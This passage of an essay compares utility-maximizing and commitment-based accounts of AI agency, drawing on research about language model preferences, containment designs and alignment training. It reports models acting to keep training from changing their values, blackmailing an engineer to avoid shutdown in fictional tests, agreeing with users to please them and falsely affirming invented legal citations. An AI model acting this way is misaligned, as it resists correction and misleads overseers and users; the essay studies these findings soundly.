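- Engineers have to check the whole policy instead of verifying its parts separately.

Their alternative, the Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt (GRACE), has three parts. A *moral module* applies defaults to the situation and works out which types of action are permissible. A *decision-making module* contains the original AI agent, which chooses how best to pursue its goal within those limits. A *guard* blocks any action that is not of a permissible type. A *moral advisor* outside the system, such as a person or committee, can object to what the agent did and give a reason.

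Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with one default for protecting private data and another, with higher priority, for following a patient's explicit wishes. A patient tells the assistant about going to a park intending to harm themselves. The patient's location is private, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module then adds a default for reporting such risks and ranks it above the privacy default, the only one that had applied in this case.

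A patient later sends a similar message and asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the risk now takes priority over privacy, but nobody has ranked it against following the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits either option, and the decision-making module chooses between them. If it chooses to report the risk by telephone, the guard can check that the number is an emergency number.

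This is closer to Brandom's account than the belief–desire–intention loop is, because the advisor gives a reason for the challenge and the system changes its norms in response. The revised norms apply to later cases, somewhat as a judge's decision does in common law. But the second message shows a weakness in the system, which is that when the defaults do not settle whether to report a risk to someone's life, the decision is left to the module that pursues the assistant's goal, at least until the advisor steps in again.

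GRACE also gives the advisor the final say, though Jahn and colleagues allow that the AI agent might challenge the defaults. The advisor's feedback revises the limits on the agent's goal, not the goal itself. If the decision-making module were a capable maximizer, it could still have an incentive to find actions that the guard would wrongly let through. Two proof-of-concept programs, one using reinforcement learning and one using a language model, suggest that the approach is feasible. Jahn and colleagues have not yet measured how reliably the full system follows its norms or how much performance it loses by doing so.

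### Whether a program can answer for what it does

A follower of Brandom could object that all these programs merely conform to norms, as a thermostat does. GRACE's guard, for example, may block a call because the number is not on a list, without being responsible for whether the list is right.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a related problem with delegating work to AI. A manager can ask a human subordinate whether she sees why something matters, and correct her if she has misunderstood. An AI agent may give a good answer, but the conversation may not change how it behaves. In Baum and colleagues' example, the head of a research group has an AI agent handle her correspondence. They hold her answerable for what it does, even if she is not at fault, because she was able to take precautions beforehand.

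Someone who defends the programs can accept all this and still deny that the commitment model is too vague to use. To predict what a program will do, an engineer needs to know whether its behaviour depends on the relevant reasons. Baum and colleagues use a test from earlier work on human control of machines, in which a system *tracks* a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. A program with only the Journeys and Undertaking defaults should recommend the bypass if the engineer tells it that the town has released the planner, but its advice should stay the same if she tells it only that the planner has grown tired of wading birds. She can run this test without deciding whether the program has commitments in Brandom's full sense.

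The planner can then answer for the program. The clerk attributes its defaults to her, and the residents ask her to defend them. But this requires her to know which reasons the program is acting on. An AI agent whose behaviour comes entirely from training may have no list of defaults for her to read, so she might be unable to tell the residents why it chose a route through the marsh.

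## What tests of current AI systems show about their goals

Researchers can offer an AI agent choices and see what it does, even when they can't read its reasons from a list. Most such tests use language models, which learn to continue text by training on a vast amount of writing and are then trained further to respond to people. A language model can rank outcomes, state a goal and defend it, so either model of agency might fit. If it maximizes expected utility, its choices should fit one stable ranking of outcomes. If it has practical commitments, it should work out what they require in new situations and give up a commitment when it can't answer a good challenge to it.

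### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a stable ranking of possible events in 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each pair of events they presented, the model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each event.

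They then looked for utilities that would explain the results. They treated the utility of each event as varying around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose saving a marsh has an average utility of 1, shorter journeys have 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The difference and the square root are both 0.6, so the model should choose the marsh Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of the time. Cyclic preferences would fit this formula badly, because the event with the higher average should always win more than half the time.

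More capable AI models fit the expected-utility model better on most measures. They chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three events formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent. The utility of a lottery, as implied by a model's choices, also came closer to the lottery's expected utility. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

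However, when Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums later, more capable models discounted the future more nearly *hyperbolically*, as people tend to. For example, an agent might value a sum *n* months away at 1/(1 + 0.1*n*) of its face value. It would then take $1,000 now over $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. But if both payments were a year further off, it would value them at $455 and $470 and prefer to wait for the larger one. After that year, it would switch to the $1,000 even if it had learned nothing new.

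In the two models that Mazeika and colleagues checked, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the answers were stable under rewording. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across versions of the question with different phrasing, typing errors or different option labels. They also changed little when the question followed long passages of unrelated computer code. Each correlation covers many events, so it could be high even if the models reversed some close choices.

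The order of the options did matter when a model had no clear preference. In those cases, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", regardless of which event had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick an option. The model could also be unable to compare the options, like the planner who couldn't compare the bypass with the marsh. Slightly improving one option would help distinguish these explanations, because an indifferent model should then prefer the improved option.

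The expected-utility model would have predicted most of these results for a capable agent. The commitment model predicts very little about parrots and property rights, because an agent may have no commitments about them. It is more useful when an agent's choices may conflict with what it says. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly. A scorekeeper would say that these choices commit GPT-4o to a ranking it does not acknowledge, and would ask it to defend the ranking or give it up.

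### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found extend to new cases. If a model prefers a bypass to a new library when the bypass saves six minutes, it should also prefer the bypass when it saves ten. For each of 100 statements, most of them about more serious matters than roads, they wrote seven versions, ordered from least to most attractive. They had each model compare every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 series of seven win rates per model, and a series passed if the win rate never fell as the statement became more attractive.

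On average, 59.5 per cent of the series passed. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. A model might therefore prefer saving ten minutes to saving six, saving six minutes to the library, and the library to saving ten minutes, which is the kind of cycle a money pump exploits.

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of series that passed was as follows, where "reasoning" means working through the question before answering:

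| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning did not help every model. GLM-4.5 scored 79.5 per cent without it and 70.7 per cent with it. The effect of size is also hard to isolate, because developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which Ajayi and colleagues suggest may itself make the smaller models more coherent.

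The test is strict because a single fall in a series of six steps counts as a failure. If falls were independent, a chance of about 8 per cent at each step would be enough to produce the average score, and most of the series did rise overall. The test is also lenient, because a model that chose the library every time would pass, however many minutes the bypass saved. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning, although its average win rates hardly rose between the worst versions and the best. The scores are therefore a rough measure of coherence, but the contrast with the direct comparisons is difficult to explain if each model has one stable utility function.

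The models did worst on personal freedom and religion and best on statements about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the text the models learned from contains more disagreement about personal freedom and religion, and that the models reproduce it.

On the commitment model, an agent can have conflicting commitments without noticing. It should find more of these conflicts if it works out the consequences of each commitment before it answers, which fits the finding that GPT-5.4 benefits from reasoning. But comparing utilities also takes thought, so this finding does not favour either model. A more informative test would be to show an AI system a cycle among three of its own preferences and ask it to resolve the conflict. An agent with practical commitments should give up one of the three preferences, explain why, and choose accordingly from then on.

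Answers to hypothetical questions may also be a poor guide to what a model will do. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose actions with uncertain outcomes. Preferences inferred from those choices described their later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. This is more of a problem for anyone who takes a model's statements as commitments to act than for a decision theorist, who can fit utilities to choices and ignore what the agent says.

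*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model as more like a population than a person, because it learned from the writing of many people. On this account, a model's values are a range of possible responses, and the context and the model's reasoning determine which one appears. If this is right, the model may lack both a single utility function and a single point of view from which to answer for its commitments.

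### Whether models protect their goals

Mazeika and colleagues also tested for something like a maximizer's motive to protect its goals. They took pairs of events that a model clearly ranked and described a future in which that ranking would be reversed. Larger models rated these futures lower, especially when the two events were far apart in utility. The measure depends on the size of the reversal, but the commitment model would predict that the cause also matters, with an agent objecting less to losing a preference through a good argument than through tampering.

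Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that disliking a change is not the same as resisting it. But in 2024, researchers found that Claude 3 Opus acted to keep training from changing its values. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) concludes from this and later work that language models already value their own preservation.

In 2025, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues tested 25 AI systems and found that only one consistently tried to protect its goals from retraining. If all 25 had been expected-utility maximizers of the kind that protects its goals, this behaviour should have been common. The others may have had no stable goal to protect, may not have foreseen the change, or may have learned to accept retraining. The commitment model would not have predicted that a system would resist retraining just because it had a goal, but it would not have identified the exception either.

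### Training on reasons

If an agent's behaviour depends on reasons, teaching it why an action is wrong should affect what it does in situations unlike those used to teach it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training Anthropic's models to behave well. Their main tests were fictional scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

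The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in cases like the test. They then made other versions of this training text by instructing the model that wrote the responses to, for example, acknowledge uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training, but the responses still contained more explicit reasoning about ethics. In another set of examples, a person rather than the AI faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer.

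| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice therefore worked as well as 28 times as much text about cases like the test, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a last step in preparing it, Kutasov and colleagues rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its Claude models should behave. When they left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

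The commitment model explains these results naturally. If an AI system has learned that threatening someone to get one's way is wrong because it is coercive, that reason applies whether the threat comes from the system or from a person seeking its advice. The expected-utility model does not predict that explanations help. A theorist could add that explanations clarify which utility function the trainers have in mind, since many functions fit a list of good actions without explanations.

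The experiment does not establish that the model acts *for* the reasons it learned to give. The instructions that produced more ethical reasoning also encouraged deference and openness, so the training may have made the model more cautious in general. One could test whether the model tracks those reasons, in Baum and colleagues' sense. Suppose it refuses to read a colleague's private messages because that would invade his privacy. If he has asked it to read them, it should no longer refuse on that ground. A model that had only become more cautious might still refuse.

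Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the different name weakened the influence of the character the model had learned in safety training, and that it behaved more like the AIs in stories from its training data. A new name gives an agent no reason to sabotage research, so this result suggests that the model was responding to something besides reasons. The name should also make no difference to a maximizer with a fixed utility function, unless that function includes names.

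How far such training carries over remains uncertain. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found the same problem in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on cases like the test, it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than models with the broader training.

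Results from other laboratories are also mixed. OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its behaviour on a range of other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results in one openly available OpenAI model but found much weaker effects in others. They suspect that their training examples were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

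Both models of agency have trouble explaining poor generalization. A maximizer should pursue the same goal in an unfamiliar setting, and an agent with a practical commitment should recognize that the commitment still applies there. The successes show that training can bring behaviour closer to what either model describes. The comparison between training with reasons and training with examples alone gives some support for using the commitment model to guide training.

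### Telling good arguments from bad ones

Kutasov and colleagues changed the model by training it. The residents could only argue with the planner, and a researcher could likewise use arguments to test a language model. She could give the model the goal of shortening journeys and let it draw up a road scheme. She would then challenge the goal, using a good argument in half the trials and a bad one of similar length and tone in the other half, and record whether the model keeps the goal.

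If the model had a fixed utility function that valued shorter journeys for their own sake, it would keep the goal whether the argument against it was good or bad. An agent that revises its goals for reasons would give it up more often after the good argument. A model that gave it up only to please the user would do so equally often after either. Without the bad arguments, a researcher could easily mistake this model for one that revises its goals for reasons. If a model dropped the goal 60 per cent of the time after good arguments and 55 per cent after bad ones, the quality of the argument would account for only five of those 60 percentage points.

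There is reason to expect some models to do badly on such a test. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) cites research showing that language models often agree with false statements to please the user. It also cites evidence that models produce plausible reasoning for conclusions they reached because of the question's wording.

The researcher should therefore check the model's later actions as well as its statements. If its answers accept that shorter journeys have no value in themselves, but it keeps recommending bypasses to shorten journeys, its goal has not changed. Its written reasoning will not always explain why. Lindsey reports that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason to examine a model's internal activity directly.

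### Whether an optimizing system can respond to norms

Sarma argues that no test of this kind could reveal a language model responding to norms, because systems built on optimization are incapable of it. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that responds to norms treats some violations as ruled out, whatever it would gain from them.
2. When a violation threatens, it can stop without first comparing the value of stopping with the value of going on.
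3. In a system built on optimization, maximizing a single score determines every step.
4. Such a system trades each consideration against the others and always produces its highest-scoring output.
5. So it cannot respond to norms.

Sarma is writing about models trained on human feedback. People compare a model's responses, a second program learns from these comparisons to give each response a single score, and further training makes the first model produce higher-scoring responses. Sarma says that if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Adding a filter or a separate module for norms, as GRACE does, would only manage the system from outside.

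The second premise rests on a regress argument. If an agent had to conclude by reasoning that it should stop, it would be relying on the same faculty that might be failing, and would need another monitor to check the first. Sarma therefore thinks the alarm must work more like the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a stove. But such an alarm can fail too. People usually correct their reasoning with more reasoning, their own or someone else's, and this can work well enough without being infallible.

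The third premise is the weakest. Sekatskaya says that critics who deny that language models can think confuse the training objective with the mechanism that training produces, and the same reply works against this premise. A trained model normally calculates no reward when it answers a question. It assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a probable word would not necessarily earn a high reward.

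Training with a single score can also produce a firm rule. Suppose engineers train a route-planning program and subtract a million points whenever it crosses a protected marsh. The program might learn to check for protected land first and discard any route that crosses it, without ever weighing the marsh against journey times. Sarma replies that a disposition acquired in this way is by definition a weighted part of the reward. The penalty is a weighted part of the score the engineers used, but that does not show that the trained program contains such a weight.

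Sarma's own defence of human agency supports this objection. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but Sarma says it gave them mechanisms that work by their own logic and do not calculate reproductive success at every moment. Training could likewise give a language model mechanisms that do not calculate reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has.

The first premise is also too strong for many norms. The planner who missed an appointment to help an injured cyclist was still responding to the norm of keeping promises. Brandom's norms allow defeating conditions of this kind, and only a few norms, such as a ban on torture, are plausibly boundaries that no gain could justify crossing.

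Sarma argues more convincingly that current models' apparent boundaries fail easily. Cleverly worded requests can get a model to do things it normally refuses. In one American court case, lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real, and it said they were, although it had made them up. Such failures are good evidence that these models respond to norms unreliably, but people also break norms under pressure. Sarma adds that observation can show that a system lacks the required capacity, but can never show that a system has it. If so, even perfect behaviour in every test would not count against the argument.

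Sekatskaya claims that current models already show some *weak reasons-responsiveness*. An agent shows this if it has a mechanism that, in at least some alternative situation, can recognize a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would then act on it. One of Sekatskaya's examples is a model asked to comment on a mediocre novel. It must be honest but also helpful and harmless, and since no fixed rule determines how to balance these, it has to consider what the reader wants and needs.

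The claim is probably true by the standard of weak reasons-responsiveness, but that standard is low. A model that changed its mind for one good reason and ten bad ones could still meet it. A paperclip maximizer that changed only its means could also meet it, so meeting it does not show that an agent can revise its final ends for reasons.

Sekatskaya asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons should not respond to its own. One answer is that a system, like the council clerk, can understand a reason without acting on it. A model might predict perfectly which argument would persuade the planner while its own goal stayed the same.

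### Norms that suit a role

If language models can respond to norms at least some of the time, their designers have to decide which norms to teach them. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI with norms suited to its role instead of with people's preferences. The proposal resembles Brandom's institutional pattern, as in the bank's rule about neckties. An AI adviser to the planner might have duties that don't depend on whether she prefers roads or marshes, such as reporting studies that count against her road, pointing out that the road crosses protected land, and leaving the decision to the council.

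This would spare the designers from finding a utility function for the planner or the town. Some existing systems do use a language model to turn a person's description of what she wants into numbers that another program can maximize. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, could account for such numbers, and finds that the judgments are inconsistent with each other. An adviser that maximized these numbers could recommend the wrong road even if the planner knew exactly what she wanted.

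Role-based norms leave some of the planner's questions open. An adviser can report the effects on drivers and bus passengers without deciding whose time matters more, but the council still has to decide. People also disagree about what a role requires. The planner might want an adviser that helps her make the best case for her road, while the residents want one that gives their objections equal weight. They would have to settle this by giving reasons, and might revise their answer after seeing the adviser work.

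The designers would still depend on training that may not carry over to new situations. But they could test whether the adviser follows a duty to report unfavourable studies by putting such a study among its files and seeing whether it tells the council. This test doesn't require measuring anybody's utilities.
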